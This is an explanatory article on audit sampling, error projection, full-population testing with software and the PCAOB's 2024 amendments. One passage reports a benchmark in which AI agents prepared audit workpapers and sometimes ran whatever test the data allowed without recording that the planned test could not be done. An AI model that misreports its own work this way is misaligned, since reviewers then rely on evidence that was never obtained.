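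A statistical sample lets the auditor calculate the allowance. In the wholesaler's sample with two errors, the projection was $70,000 and the Stringer bound was $418,000, so the allowance was $348,000. Another technique in the survey was to reject the balance if the projection exceeded half of tolerable misstatement, and to use judgement if it was smaller. Tolerable misstatement here is $300,000, so the projection is below half and the team could use its judgement to accept the balance, even though the Stringer bound is above $300,000. A team that always accepted the balance when the projection was below half would do so 19 per cent of the time if $300,000 of the balance was wholly false.

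The auditor also has to find out why each error happened, as with a missing signature. If the cause is fraud, the inquiry has to be much wider. If there are more errors than the risk assessments implied, the PCAOB tells the auditor to revise those assessments and consider changing other tests that relied on them. For example, if the errors show that the wholesaler's controls were useless, control risk rises from 50 to 100 per cent and the auditor needs 100 selections instead of 77.

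The auditor can then extend the work or ask the company to correct the balance. Correcting only the two errors found in the wholesaler's sample, which totalled $23,000, would still leave a projected error of $47,000 and an upper bound of $395,000. The company would also have to search the rest of the ledger for similar errors, and the auditor would have to test the result. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14* requires the auditor to include projected errors, as well as those he found, when he adds up the misstatements in the accounts as a whole.

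More sampling does not help if the problem lies outside the items sampled. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* considers companies whose estimates leave out critical information because a control failed. Auditing standards then require tests that can identify what is missing. An auditor who only checks more of the company's calculations may find them all correct and still miss the omission.

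### Setting an error aside as an anomaly

Auditors sometimes decide that an error is a one-off and leave it out of the projection. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo argued in 1986 that this leads them to underestimate the total error. They compared the population to an urn in which black balls are correct items and red balls are errors. If an auditor draws 100 objects from an urn of 1,000 and gets two red balls and one red cube, counting all three as errors gives an estimate of 30 red objects, while treating the cube as unique gives about 21.

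If the urn contains only one cube, projecting it counts one error as ten. But the urn might also contain a red cone, a red disc and several other odd shapes. If it holds ten odd shapes, a sample of 100 will contain one on average. An auditor who treats that one as unique leaves the other nine out of the estimate. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo thought auditors could seldom rule out other odd errors, because every accounting error has something unique about it. They found that a large majority of auditors favoured isolating errors that looked unique.

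Wheeler and two co-authors replied in 1997 that leaving out a unique error can make the estimate more accurate. The estimate is then too low on average, but it varies less from sample to sample. They showed that the lower variation can outweigh the bias when there are very few other unusual errors. The auditor therefore needs to know how many such errors the population contains, which is hard to judge from one sample.

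Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues (2004) studied the practice in *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts*, after the Netherlands Court of Audit asked for help with a long-standing dispute over it. In their example, an auditor selects 100 individual euros from an account of €1 million and can accept a total error of up to €40,000. One error in the sample raises the upper bound on the total error to €47,500, so the account fails.

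The auditor then notices that this error could occur only in personnel costs, which make up €200,000 of the account. He examines all of them and finds a total error of €5,000. The 80 selections from the other €800,000 contained no errors, which gives an upper bound of €30,000 on the error in that part. The new total is €35,000, and the account passes.

This procedure gives an account that failed the first test a second chance to pass, even though each step looks reasonable. Hendriks and colleagues calculated how often an auditor would wrongly approve an account when 5 per cent of the money is false, spread evenly over groups of equal size, and the limit is 4 per cent. The auditor makes about 120 selections, fully examines every group in which he finds an error and cannot correct the errors. The rate of wrongful approval is 0.2 per cent with two groups and 23 per cent with 11. With 17 groups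 it is 59 per cent, because he can find errors in five groups and still approve the account.

In a more extreme case, the auditor treats every error as unique and puts each item in a group of its own. He then almost always approves the account even when 11 per cent of it is false, nearly three times the limit. Correcting the errors reduces the risk of wrong approval but does not remove it. In the examples with correction, that risk was 3 to 7 per cent for samples of about 100, and 11 to 18 per cent for the minimum sample of 75 with at least three groups.

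Hendriks and colleagues looked for cases where the practice fails, so these figures do not measure how often it fails in real audits. The result for two groups suggests that isolation can be safe when the groups are few and large. The PCAOB also lets auditors divide a population into groups and project each group's errors separately. An auditor who expects personnel costs to have a different pattern of errors should separate them before drawing the sample, so that the group cannot be defined to isolate an inconvenient error.

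### How auditors have handled errors

Experiments have tested what leads auditors to treat an error as isolated instead of projecting it to the whole population. In *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency on Projection*, telling auditors that an error was limited to a well-defined part of the population strongly affected their decisions, however common the error seemed. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997), 141 auditors from five of the six largest firms judged six errors each. Those with more relevant experience, or from firms with more structured methods, were more likely to project the errors. The level of control risk made no difference. In *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003), 78 government auditors given four cases tended to project systematic errors.

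These experiments used invented cases, whereas *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors* (Elder and Allen, 1998) examined inventory and receivables errors from real audits by three large firms. The auditors often failed to project errors, and the reason they recorded most often was that the error was immaterial. They did not explicitly consider sampling risk. Elder and Allen suggest that auditors mainly used the argument that an error was confined to one area to dismiss large errors.

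A small error in a sample can indicate a large one in the population. Suppose the ledger shows one of the wholesaler's accounts at $2,000 when it should be $1,600. The $400 difference is 20% of the recorded amount, a taint of 0.2, so the projected error is $20,000 and the upper bound rises by about $35,000.

More recent evidence is more encouraging. Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, studied 160 audit samples from one large firm, taken after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the regulation of American audits. Compared with earlier studies, they found fewer and smaller errors, larger samples, and auditors who followed the standards more closely when evaluating errors. Other firms may have improved less.

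Field studies also depend on the errors that auditors notice. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* points out that most of these studies assume either that auditors missed few errors or that the missed errors resemble those found.

In 2015, the firms' own sampling experts told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams still had problems, the biggest of which was dealing with projected errors. One said that teams sometimes ignored a small error because they did not realise that its projection, plus sampling risk, might be material. Another said that most auditors could not recalculate a projection by hand and did not understand which errors produced large projections.

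Their policies on anomalies also differed. One firm banned treating errors as anomalies. At another, teams isolated errors in fewer than half of their samples for tests of details and did not have to consult anyone outside the team. A ban will sometimes make an auditor project an error that was unique, but the harm is usually limited to extra work. Leaving the choice to the team is riskier, because the people who decide whether an error counts would also have to do the extra work if it did.

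### What inspectors have found

According to Christensen and colleagues, the PCAOB's report on its inspections from 2004 to 2007 noted that auditors struggled to resolve errors in samples. In 2014 the PCAOB criticised sampling in tests of revenue. Some firms responded by testing more individual sales. One firm required teams to test at least 25 items in audits under PCAOB standards, even when they also used analytical procedures. If tolerable misstatement is 3 per cent of the total, finding no errors in 25 selections gives 53 per cent confidence that misstatement is within that limit.

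More recently, the PCAOB's chair called a 46 per cent deficiency rate in inspected audits "unacceptably high". That figure covers deficiencies of every kind, so it does not show how often auditors misjudge samples. It also does not mean that 46 per cent of the audit opinions were wrong, since an auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct.

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that audit opinions are extremely accurate. They estimate that the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements (corrections to published accounts) averages about 0.025 per cent of total market value a year. This is good evidence that known audit failures cost investors little overall. But the estimate cannot include undiscovered misstatements, and an auditor who dismisses a genuine warning as an anomaly may help to keep one hidden.

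## Testing every record with software

Auditors gave up checking every entry because it took clerks too long. Computers made some of these checks fast enough to run on every entry again. In full-population testing, the auditor applies an automated test to every record in a population, which removes sampling risk from that test. A program can compare 60,000 invoices with their orders in minutes, while a clerk who spent two minutes on each would need 2,000 hours.

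### From Auditape to AI agents

In the 1960s companies were moving their ledgers onto magnetic tape, which an auditor could not read without a computer. The client could print the records, but the printouts were too long to search by hand. The large American accounting firms therefore wrote their own programs. *A comparative analysis of Haskins and Sells' "Auditape"* (1972), a master's thesis, examines three that the firms had developed independently: Haskins & Sells' Auditape, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell's System 2170 and Alexander Grant's Audassist.

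*Generalized computer audit programs* describes two ways to deal with clients' different computers. Programmers could write a conversion program for each client that copied its files onto tape in a standard format, or they could write one set of general routines for a range of compatible computers. Auditape was a set of general routines that auditors could use without knowing anything about programming. *50 years ago* reprints a passage by an early user who liked being able to select and print items from a mass of data instead of searching long printouts. The US National Bureau of Standards (1977) later surveyed the available packages, including their features and cost.

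Auditors were slow to go much further. In 2015 *Data analytics for auditors*, an article in the Journal of Accountancy, quoted Miklos Vasarhelyi, who ran an accounting research centre at Rutgers University, as saying that the profession was "still not doing very much with Big Data". *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) cites an FRC review that found Britain's six largest firms were investing heavily in data analytics in 2015. It also cites interviews with firms in Norway, published in 2020, which found that auditors liked the tools but made limited use of the more advanced ones.

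Current platforms run many tests at once. The software company MindBridge says its May 2026 release applies a library of tests to every transaction in a client's ledger and groups the results by the kind of misstatement they might indicate. Developers have also begun to test AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs and fill in the auditor's working papers.

### The three-way match, step by step

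Suppose the wholesaler recorded $80 million of purchases in the year. For each purchase it should have an order, a delivery record from its warehouse and an invoice from the supplier. In a three-way match, the auditor checks that all three agree.

The auditor first asks for every order, delivery record and invoice, with the supplier, item, quantity, price, date and order number. He also needs some orders from the previous year, because the wholesaler may have ordered goods in December that arrived in January.

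Next, he reconciles the data to the ledger. The invoices in the file add up to $78.8 million, $1.2 million less than the ledger shows. The file is missing 900 invoices from a warehouse that the wholesaler bought during the year, which uses a different system. If the auditor had skipped this step, he would have tested 59,100 invoices and believed he had tested them all. Adding the missing ones brings the population to 60,000.

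He then writes the rule. An invoice passes if it meets three conditions:

- Its order number belongs to an approved order from the same supplier.
- The quantity invoiced so far on that order does not exceed the quantity received.
- The price is no more than 2 per cent above the price on the order.

The second condition uses running totals because suppliers often deliver in parts. If 60 units of a 100-unit order arrive one week and 40 the next, each with its own invoice, a rule that compared each invoice with the full order would wrongly flag both.

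The software runs the rule on all 60,000 invoices. Five of them might look like this.

| Invoice | Ordered | Received | Invoiced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at $20 | 100 | 100 at $20 | Passes |
| B | 100 at $20 | 80 | 100 at $20 | $400 for goods not received |
| C | 50 at $12 | 50 | 50 at $15 | $150 above the agreed price |
| D | No order | No record | $9,000 | No order or delivery |
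| E | Same order as A | Same delivery as A | 100 at $20 | $2,000 invoiced twice |

B to E go on a list of exceptions. *Technology FAQ Investigating Exceptions Materiality* (2023), by staff of the international auditing standards board (IAASB), explains that the auditor investigates an exception to find out whether a deviation or misstatement actually exists. Invoice B, for example, could be wrong, or the warehouse could have forgotten to record 20 units. If the wholesaler's own system is supposed to block payment of unmatched invoices, the list also shows where somebody bypassed that control. The FRC has also issued guidance on dealing with outliers.

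Small choices in the rule can have large effects. If every supplier charged 2 per cent too much, all the invoices would pass, but the overcharges would total almost $1.6 million, more than five times the $300,000 error the auditor would tolerate in the wholesaler's receivables. To guard against this, he can have the software add up the price differences on the invoices that passed.

A programming mistake can affect every record. Suppose the wholesaler's system fills in the ordered quantity whenever the warehouse leaves the received quantity blank. An invoice for ordered goods that never arrived could then pass, because the data would show a full delivery. The auditor can look for such mistakes by running the rule on a few invented records for which he knows the right answer.

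The auditor can also run the match in the other direction to list deliveries that have no invoice. Some of these deliveries will have created debts that the wholesaler has not recorded. Monetary unit sampling cannot find these debts, but the match can, as long as the warehouse recorded the delivery.

PwC's *Risk attribute sampling* lists the three-way match among the firm's tests of whole populations, along with searches for duplicate payments, invalid bank accounts and "ghost employees", who are on the payroll but do not work for the company.

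### What a matching record does not prove

Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling?* (2025) argues that full-population testing is becoming a practical necessity for British firms. An auditor can check the VAT treatment, approval limit and ledger code of every invoice instead of testing perhaps 100. This is a gain, but the software checks records only against other records. It can check whether the VAT rate suits the product code, but not whether the clerk chose the right code for the goods supplied.

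An auditor can check a sampled invoice against evidence outside the data by reading the carrier's signed delivery note, looking for the goods in the warehouse or asking the supplier whether the sale took place. Doing this for 60,000 invoices would be as impractical as checking every transaction of a Victorian railway.

The chance of catching a particular false invoice is the chance that the auditor examines it, multiplied by the chance that the examination exposes it. In a random sample of 100 from 60,000, each invoice has a 1 in 600 chance of selection. If asking the supplier would expose a false invoice nine times in ten, the overall chance of catching it is 0.15 per cent. The software examines every invoice, so a rule that exposed just 1 per cent of false ones would be more likely to catch it than the sample would.

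The comparison changes if a dishonest purchasing manager can create all three records. Suppose 1,200 of the invoices, 2 per cent, come from a company he invented, and each has a matching order and delivery record. The three-way match will pass them all. A random sample of 100 invoices, each checked with the supplier by a method that detects a fake nine times in ten, has an 84 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Software is therefore better than a sample at finding rare errors that leave a trace in the data, but worse at finding common errors that leave none. An auditor can use both by drawing a random sample from the invoices that passed the match.

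AI can let software compare more kinds of records. In *From Sampling to Continuous Assurance*, Wang and Vasudevan describe using it to turn customer documents into data, so that an auditor can compare all of them, rather than a sample, with the company's main system. This could expose a ledger entry that disagrees with the document behind it. But if the AI misread 1 per cent of 60,000 documents, it could produce 600 false exceptions. The comparison would also miss a forged document that agrees with the ledger.

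### A comparison with sampling on purchase data

In *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*, Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared full-population testing of purchase transactions with traditional sampling. They concluded that full-population testing identified problematic transactions more effectively and efficiently.

The result of any such comparison depends on what counts as problematic. Suppose it means breaking one of the software's rules, and 300 of the wholesaler's 60,000 invoices do so. Full testing will find all 300 by definition. Random samples of 100 invoices will contain an average of 0.5 of them, and 61 per cent of such samples will contain none. Full testing would find more problematic invoices by this definition even if all 300 were harmless and the false invoices had perfect paperwork.

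A comparison would be more informative if the researchers identified the bad transactions in some other way, such as by asking suppliers, or planted false ones with matching records. It should also account for the methods' different purposes. An auditor draws a random sample mainly to estimate how large the total error in a balance could be, and can do that without finding most of the errors. Any measure of efficiency should include the hours auditors spend investigating exceptions as well as the time the software takes to list them.

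### Testing journal entries

Transactions reach the ledger through journal entries, each of which records equal amounts in at least two accounts. A credit sale, for example, adds the same amount to sales and to what customers owe. Software makes most of these entries from invoices and payments. Accountants enter the rest by hand, often at the end of the year, to record corrections and estimates. Auditors check manual entries especially closely because a senior manager could use one to raise reported profit without creating an order, a delivery or an invoice.

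The auditor first checks that the file contains all the year's entries. Suppose the wholesaler's customers owed $9.2 million at the start of the year. The entries in the file add $101.0 million of sales and deduct $100.2 million of payments and other credits, which gives the $10.0 million in the closing balance sheet. If the total came to $9.6 million instead, the auditor would ask for the missing entries. If both an entry and its reversal were removed, the total would stay the same because the two cancel out, but a gap in the numbering of the entries might reveal the removal.

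The auditor then selects the riskier entries. Of 400,000 entries, perhaps 12,000 are manual. Of those, 900 date from the last week of the year or later, and 35 of these increase sales. The auditor can examine all 35 by asking who made each entry, why, and what evidence supports it. Other common filters select entries with round amounts, entries made at night, entries without descriptions, and entries just below the limit above which a second person must approve them.

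Each filter reflects a guess about how someone would cheat. If a manager spread false sales over the year, a filter that selects only entries from the final week would miss most of them. If the auditor dropped the date filter to allow for this, he would have many more entries to examine.

### Ranking entries when no rule is known

Auditors can also have software look for unusual entries without specifying in advance what a false entry looks like. One simple method counts how often each pair of accounts appears together and lists the entries with the rarest pairs first. Receivables and sales might appear together 90,000 times, but vehicles and sales only once, because companies seldom record a new van by increasing their sales. That single entry would go to the top of the list.

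Another method measures how far an amount is from its usual level. If monthly rent averages $40,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, a payment of $46,000 is six standard deviations above average.

Machine-learning methods can combine many features at once. An isolation forest splits the entries repeatedly at random points, for example into those above and below $37,000, and then into those before and after 6 p.m. A $900,000 entry at 3 a.m. is usually alone after a few splits, while an ordinary $500 afternoon sale is still grouped with many others. The software repeats this with different random splits and ranks each entry by the average number of splits needed to isolate it.

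An isolation forest uses unsupervised learning, which needs no examples of known errors. Supervised learning uses past entries that auditors have marked as right or wrong. It can work well for errors that recur, but auditors have few confirmed frauds to train it on, and the next fraud may look different. *Application of Outlier Detection Methods in Audit Analytics*, by Fulcer, Gu and colleagues, contrasts both approaches with filters that experts write by hand. *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, by Wei, Cho and colleagues, including a member of Grant Thornton Australia, applies unsupervised learning to general-ledger data. *Full Population Testing* applies a related approach, Multidimensional Audit Data Sampling, to changes in ledger balances.

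An unusual entry may well be correct. The $46,000 rent payment might reflect a new lease, and the 3 a.m. entry might come from an accountant abroad. Suppose 40 of the wholesaler's 400,000 entries are wrong, and the software flags the most unusual 1 per cent, or 4,000 entries. If these include 30 of the 40 wrong ones, a flagged entry is 75 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but 99.25 per cent of the flagged entries are still correct.

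Wrong entries can also look ordinary. A clerk who steals $200 a week through false travel claims adds 52 small entries a year to thousands like them. If a company records nearly every repair as a new asset, the software may miss those errors and flag the few repairs recorded correctly.

MindBridge (2022) lets auditors choose from the ranked entries in several ways, including taking the highest-ranked ones, taking all those classed as high risk, and drawing a sample. Auditors cannot tell from errors among the highest-ranked entries how many of the others are wrong. To estimate that, they need a random sample, and Shekhar and colleagues' method lets them use the software's scores to guide the selection.

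### Whether AI has improved audits

Researchers can't easily see which tools an audit team used, so some measure the technical staff a firm employs instead. Singapore Management University's *Reimagining audits through data analytics* describes one study that did this for data analytics. Fedyk and colleagues did it for AI by searching more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest American audit firms between 2010 and 2019 for skills such as machine learning. They also interviewed 17 audit partners.

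Audit firms that increased the share of AI workers among their staff later had fewer restatements. An increase of one standard deviation over three years was associated with a 5.0 per cent reduction in the likelihood of a restatement and a 1.4 per cent reduction in the likelihood of a material restatement. Audit fees were 0.9 per cent lower a year later. The number of accounting employees was 3.6 per cent lower after three years and 7.1 per cent lower after four, with the losses concentrated among junior staff.

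AI may not have caused these associations. A well-run firm might hire more AI specialists and also train its auditors better or turn away riskier clients. Fedyk and colleagues tested some other explanations. Hiring people with general technical skills, such as software engineers, did not explain the result, and neither did the clients' own use of AI. The association was stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, as one would expect if AI was responsible and firms were using more of it.

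The association was much weaker when the researchers measured AI staff in each local office instead of across the whole firm. They attribute this to firms developing AI in central teams that supply every office. That is plausible, and the partners they interviewed described the same arrangement. But any other improvement that head office introduced everywhere would produce a similar pattern.

Restatements are also an imperfect measure of audit quality, because they include only errors that somebody later found. A fall in restatements could mean that auditors prevented more errors or that fewer errors were discovered. A firm could get better evidence by giving a new tool to randomly chosen audit teams and having independent reviewers re-examine a sample of every team's work.

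The AI in this study also predates the current language models, so its results say little about agents that prepare working papers.

### Language-model agents doing audit work

*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) proposed a five-stage test for language models. Each model receives past transactions and a financial table that may contain errors. It has to judge the table, explain any errors and correct them.

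*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on work closer to that of a junior auditor. It used records created for six fictional manufacturing and staffing companies, with an average of 179 files per company. The agent received a plan, the files and a blank workpaper (the spreadsheet in which an auditor records tests and conclusions). Each of 11 models attempted all 45 workpapers eight times. A workpaper passed only if it met all the criteria that auditors had set for it, about ten on average.

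The best model in the main comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, met 96 per cent of the criteria but passed only 69 per cent of the time, because errors add up. A worker who gets each of ten independent checks right 96 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about two-thirds of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44 per cent of the workpapers and failed all eight on about 13 per cent. If its failures had been spread randomly, it would have passed all eight on only about 5 per cent. Its failures were concentrated on certain workpapers, some of which it failed every time, so an auditor could not rely on repeated attempts to expose its mistakes.

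The results varied greatly by type of work. The table shows the average pass rate across all models and Huang and colleagues' estimate of how long the work would take an auditor without AI or automation.

| Workpaper | Average pass rate | Auditor's estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 94.5% | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68.2% | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56.1% | 3–5 hours |
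| Fixed assets | 54.2% | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52.1% | 3–5 hours |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 16.9% | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 7.6% | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4.2% | 6–10 hours |

The agents did best at checking that a file of entries was complete, which is mostly arithmetic. They did worst at tasks that require finding and weighing evidence, such as tracing a sale to an order, an invoice and a shipping record. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap, since Claude Opus 5.5 still met 88 per cent of the criteria for revenue.

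Auditors who reviewed the workpapers found that some agents had compared receivables with the client's own report of cash received instead of the bank statement. Others stopped after the most obvious file, even though another contained the details they needed. When information was missing, agents sometimes tested whatever was available without recording that they could not do the test as planned. A reader of the workpaper could then believe that the auditor had evidence he never obtained.

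With more computing effort, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 44 per cent at its medium setting to 71 per cent at its maximum, while the time per workpaper rose from eight minutes to about 25. Having a second agent review and correct completed workpapers also helped. In a set of which 29 per cent had passed, Claude Opus 5.5's corrections raised the pass rate to 62 per cent. The other nine models raised it by 4 to 18 percentage points, and reviewing agents made some workpapers worse.

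Real clients would probably be harder for the agents. The fictional companies supplied most of the documents needed, and the grading left out parts of the workpapers affected by missing or faulty information. The agents also could not question staff or request another document, tasks that take up weeks of a real audit. Modus Audit, an audit-software company, supported the research and employed most of the researchers. The researchers did not measure how often human auditors would pass, so the results don't show whether agents are more or less accurate than the junior staff who normally do this work.

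The agents were faster, with median times of 7 to 12 minutes across the types of workpaper, compared with the auditors' estimates of two to twelve hours. Those estimates leave out review by a senior colleague, which the agents' work would also need. That review could take longer than usual, because the agents tended to write at length about how they had reached an answer and were less clear about what the evidence showed.

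## Turning flagged records into audit evidence

A test that runs on every record can produce more exceptions than an audit team has time to investigate. Suppose 50 of a company's 1 million journal entries for the year are wrong, and a good test flags 90 per cent of the wrong entries and 1 per cent of the right ones. It would flag 45 wrong entries and about 10,000 right ones, so about one exception in 223 would be a real error. At 15 minutes each, investigating all the exceptions would take about 2,500 hours.

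Right entries outnumber wrong ones by 20,000 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces a long list. If a share w of the entries is wrong, and the test flags a share d of the wrong entries and a share f of the right ones, the share of exceptions that are real errors is

wd / (wd + (1 − w)f).

If 0.005 per cent of entries are wrong (w = 0.00005), and a test flags 90 per cent of the wrong entries (d = 0.9) and 1 per cent of the correct ones (f = 0.01), then 0.45 per cent of the exceptions are real errors. Catching every wrong entry would raise that share only to 0.50 per cent. With d still at 0.9, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 22,000 for half the exceptions to be real errors.

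A long list of false alarms could also make staff careless. A junior auditor who worked through the exceptions in random order would clear about 217 harmless exceptions, on average, before reaching the first real error. By then he might accept any plausible explanation. If he wrongly cleared a third of the real errors, the team would still spend the full 2,500 hours but find only 30 of the 45. A supervisor could check for this by slipping a few entries known to be wrong into the list.

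### Shortening the list

The auditor can reduce the work in several ways. The table compares them using illustrative figures.

| Approach | Exceptions investigated | Hours | Wrong entries found | Wrong entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every exception | 10,045 | 2,511 | 45 | 5 |
| Tighten the rule | 1,030 | 258 | 30 | 20 |
| Group exceptions by cause | 2,045 | 511 | 45 | 5 |
| Rank them and take the top 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 30 | 20 |
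| Draw 300 at random | 300 | 75 | 1 or 2 | 48 or 49 |

An auditor who had flagged every entry made after 6 p.m. could tighten the rule by flagging only the large ones. In the table, the tighter rule flags 0.1 per cent of the correct entries instead of 1 per cent, but it catches only 60 per cent of the incorrect ones. It misses 15 more errors than the first rule, and these never appear on any list. The auditor should therefore set the rule by how much error he can accept, rather than adjust it until the list fits his budget.

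Grouping works when many exceptions have the same harmless cause. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), a set of rule changes for audits that use software, gives the example of invoices that differ from payments because of exchange rates. Suppose this seems to explain 8,000 of the exceptions. The auditor confirms that the contracts allow payment in another currency and has the software recalculate each difference from published rates. If the rates explain all 8,000, he can clear them together and investigate the other 2,045.

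The auditor should test the explanation on every item in the group. If he checked ten of 8,000 items and cleared the rest because they also came from foreign customers, he might clear a stolen payment. The PCAOB allows grouping in some cases but warns that grouping may not be appropriate when the exceptions are unrelated.

Ranking exceptions by a risk score and investigating only the highest has much the same effect as tightening the rule. With ranking, though, the auditor keeps a list of the 9,045 exceptions he did not investigate and can draw a sample from it. Ranking by amount can also limit the possible overstatement. If the remaining exceptions total $250,000, they cannot be overstated by more than that, even if every one is false, though they could be understated by more.

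A random sample of exceptions is a poor way to find errors, because about 26 per cent of samples of 300 would contain none of the 45 errors. It can still support an estimate of how many there are. If all 300 sampled exceptions are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 100 of the 10,045 exceptions are wrong. If one is wrong, the auditor has to project that error to all 10,045, which gives an estimate of about 33 errors.

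Several commenters on the PCAOB's draft asked whether auditors could sample the exceptions or had to test them all. The PCAOB left the choice to auditors, as long as their work produces enough evidence for the purpose of the test. It is usually best to start by grouping the exceptions by cause, because auditors won't miss real errors if they can verify the cause of each item. They can then examine the largest of the remaining exceptions and sample the rest.

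### Drawing conclusions about unflagged entries

In this example, 989,955 entries passed the test, and five of them are wrong. The auditor knows only that none of these entries broke the rule. He also cannot project the exceptions' error rate onto them, because the exceptions were picked for being unusual.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged entries can reveal a common error that the rule cannot detect, such as the invented supplier's invoices that passed the three-way match. If all 300 entries in a sample are correct, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of the unflagged entries are wrong. That could still be 9,900 entries, so the sample cannot confirm that the test missed only five.

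The auditor could also measure the test's detection rate by running it on a copy of the data with 100 known errors added. If it flags 90 of them, and he has confirmed 45 real errors among the exceptions, he can estimate that the company's entries contain 45 / 0.9, or 50, errors in all. With only 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 95 per cent, so the test may have missed between two and ten real errors. This method works only if the real errors resemble the planted ones, which they may not if someone who knows the rule has designed false entries to pass it.

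The 2024 amendments restate that auditors who select specific items to test must also decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a misstatement that is material, alone or combined with others. If there is, they must test for it.

Commenters asked the PCAOB whether a test of a whole population that flags nothing is enough evidence by itself, and the PCAOB declined to give a general answer. In its example, an auditor uses a company's own records to match the quantities it invoiced to the quantities it shipped. The auditor may also need to examine a sample of customers' orders and cash receipts, which come from outside the company. This caution makes sense because a test may flag nothing when there are no errors, when the test's rule is faulty, or when one dishonest person wrote both sets of records.

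### Investigating one exception

Suppose the software compares invoice dates with shipping dates and flags an $18,000 sale. The wholesaler invoiced it on 30 December, but the warehouse recorded the goods as leaving on 3 January. If the customer becomes the owner when the goods leave, the sale belongs to the following year, and this year's sales are $18,000 too high.

The auditor should first check that the difference is not a data error. For instance, the software may have read 3/1 as 1 March. He then asks the sales manager, who says the warehouse entered the wrong date. Under PCAOB standards, an answer from management is not enough evidence by itself, so the auditor asks the carrier when it collected the goods.

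If the carrier collected the goods on 3 January, the auditor has found a misstatement. If it collected them on 30 December, the sale is correct and the warehouse's record is wrong, though that error may point to a weakness in the company's controls. If the wholesaler's system should have blocked invoices for goods still in the warehouse, an early invoice is evidence of both a misstatement and a failed control. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether exceptions, individually and in aggregate, indicate misstatements or control deficiencies.

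Auditors who investigate every entry the software flagged can add up the errors they find without projecting them. If they investigate only a random sample of the flagged entries, they have to project the errors in the sample onto all the flagged entries. Either way, the total leaves out errors in entries the software did not flag.

### What the PCAOB changed in 2024

The PCAOB began studying auditors' use of data and software in 2017. It found that auditors used data analysis mainly to identify risks, and increasingly to test recorded amounts. Its inspectors had found that some audit teams did not evaluate exceptions properly or check whether the company's data was reliable. Other auditors seemed reluctant to use the tools because they were unsure what the standards allowed.

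The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so a company that reports by calendar year will first be audited under them for 2026. The amendments do not require auditors to use software, although an investor group had asked the PCAOB to consider requiring some kinds of tool.

One dispute was over what counts as a test of details. The answer matters because PCAOB standards require tests of details for every significant risk of misstatement, including any risk of fraud. For these risks, analytical procedures, which compare recorded figures with expected ones, are not enough on their own.

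Software can make the two hard to tell apart. Suppose the auditor multiplies the quantity shipped by the contract price for each of 90,000 sales, adds up the results and compares the total with total sales in the ledger. He has calculated an expected amount for every sale but compared only the totals. If one sale is overstated by $50,000 and another understated by the same amount, the errors will cancel out and the comparison won't reveal them.

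Some commenters wanted the PCAOB to stop relying on these labels and look only at the quality of the evidence. The Board kept the labels, saying that neither its own research nor the commenters had produced an analytical procedure that would be enough by itself for a significant risk. In a test of details, the auditor now has to apply procedures that suit the purpose of the test to each item selected. Comparing each of the 90,000 expected amounts with the recorded one would come much closer to meeting this requirement than comparing the totals.

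### Using one procedure for several purposes

An auditor can often learn several things from one run of the software. In a PCAOB example, the auditor uses it to analyse a company's purchasing records. The software shows how much the company paid to new suppliers, which may point to a new risk. It also matches every payment to an approved order and an invoice, which tests whether the recorded expenses are real.

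The list of new suppliers cannot replace the test of expenses. If the wholesaler paid $2 million to 40 new suppliers, the auditor knows which payments to examine, but he has not yet tested any of them. The amendments therefore require an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose to achieve each purpose. If the matching fails because half the order numbers are missing, he can still use the list of new suppliers, but he needs another test of the expenses.

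The PCAOB's draft said that the auditor should "design and perform" the procedure to meet each purpose. Several commenters objected that auditors would have to know every purpose in advance, whereas they often discover new uses for an analysis as they work. The board removed the phrase. Auditors can use what they learn unexpectedly, but the working papers must show each purpose, the evidence for it and the conclusion.

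One danger of this flexibility is that an auditor who ran an analysis to look for risks may be tempted to save time by counting it afterwards as a test of the amounts. A reviewer can check for this by asking what result would have led the auditor to conclude that an amount was wrong.

### Testing electronic records from outside the company

Auditors usually get their data from the company, including records the company received from others. Suppose the auditor matches the wholesaler's sales to a file of bank receipts that the wholesaler supplied. If an employee had changed the payers' names on 200 of the receipts, invented sales could appear to have been paid for.

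Paragraph .10A of the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, deals with this danger. It covers information such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders that a company received from outside and gave to the auditor in electronic form. The auditor must do two things:

- Under part (a), find out where the information came from, and how the company received, stored and processed it.
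- Under part (b), test whether the company changed the information and what effect any changes had, or test the company's controls over it.

Audit firms objected mainly to part (b). The Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents auditors of American public companies, feared that auditors would have to test every piece of outside information, including each PDF that a client uploaded. It thought the Board was treating all such information as equally likely to have changed. It also pointed out that, under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents.

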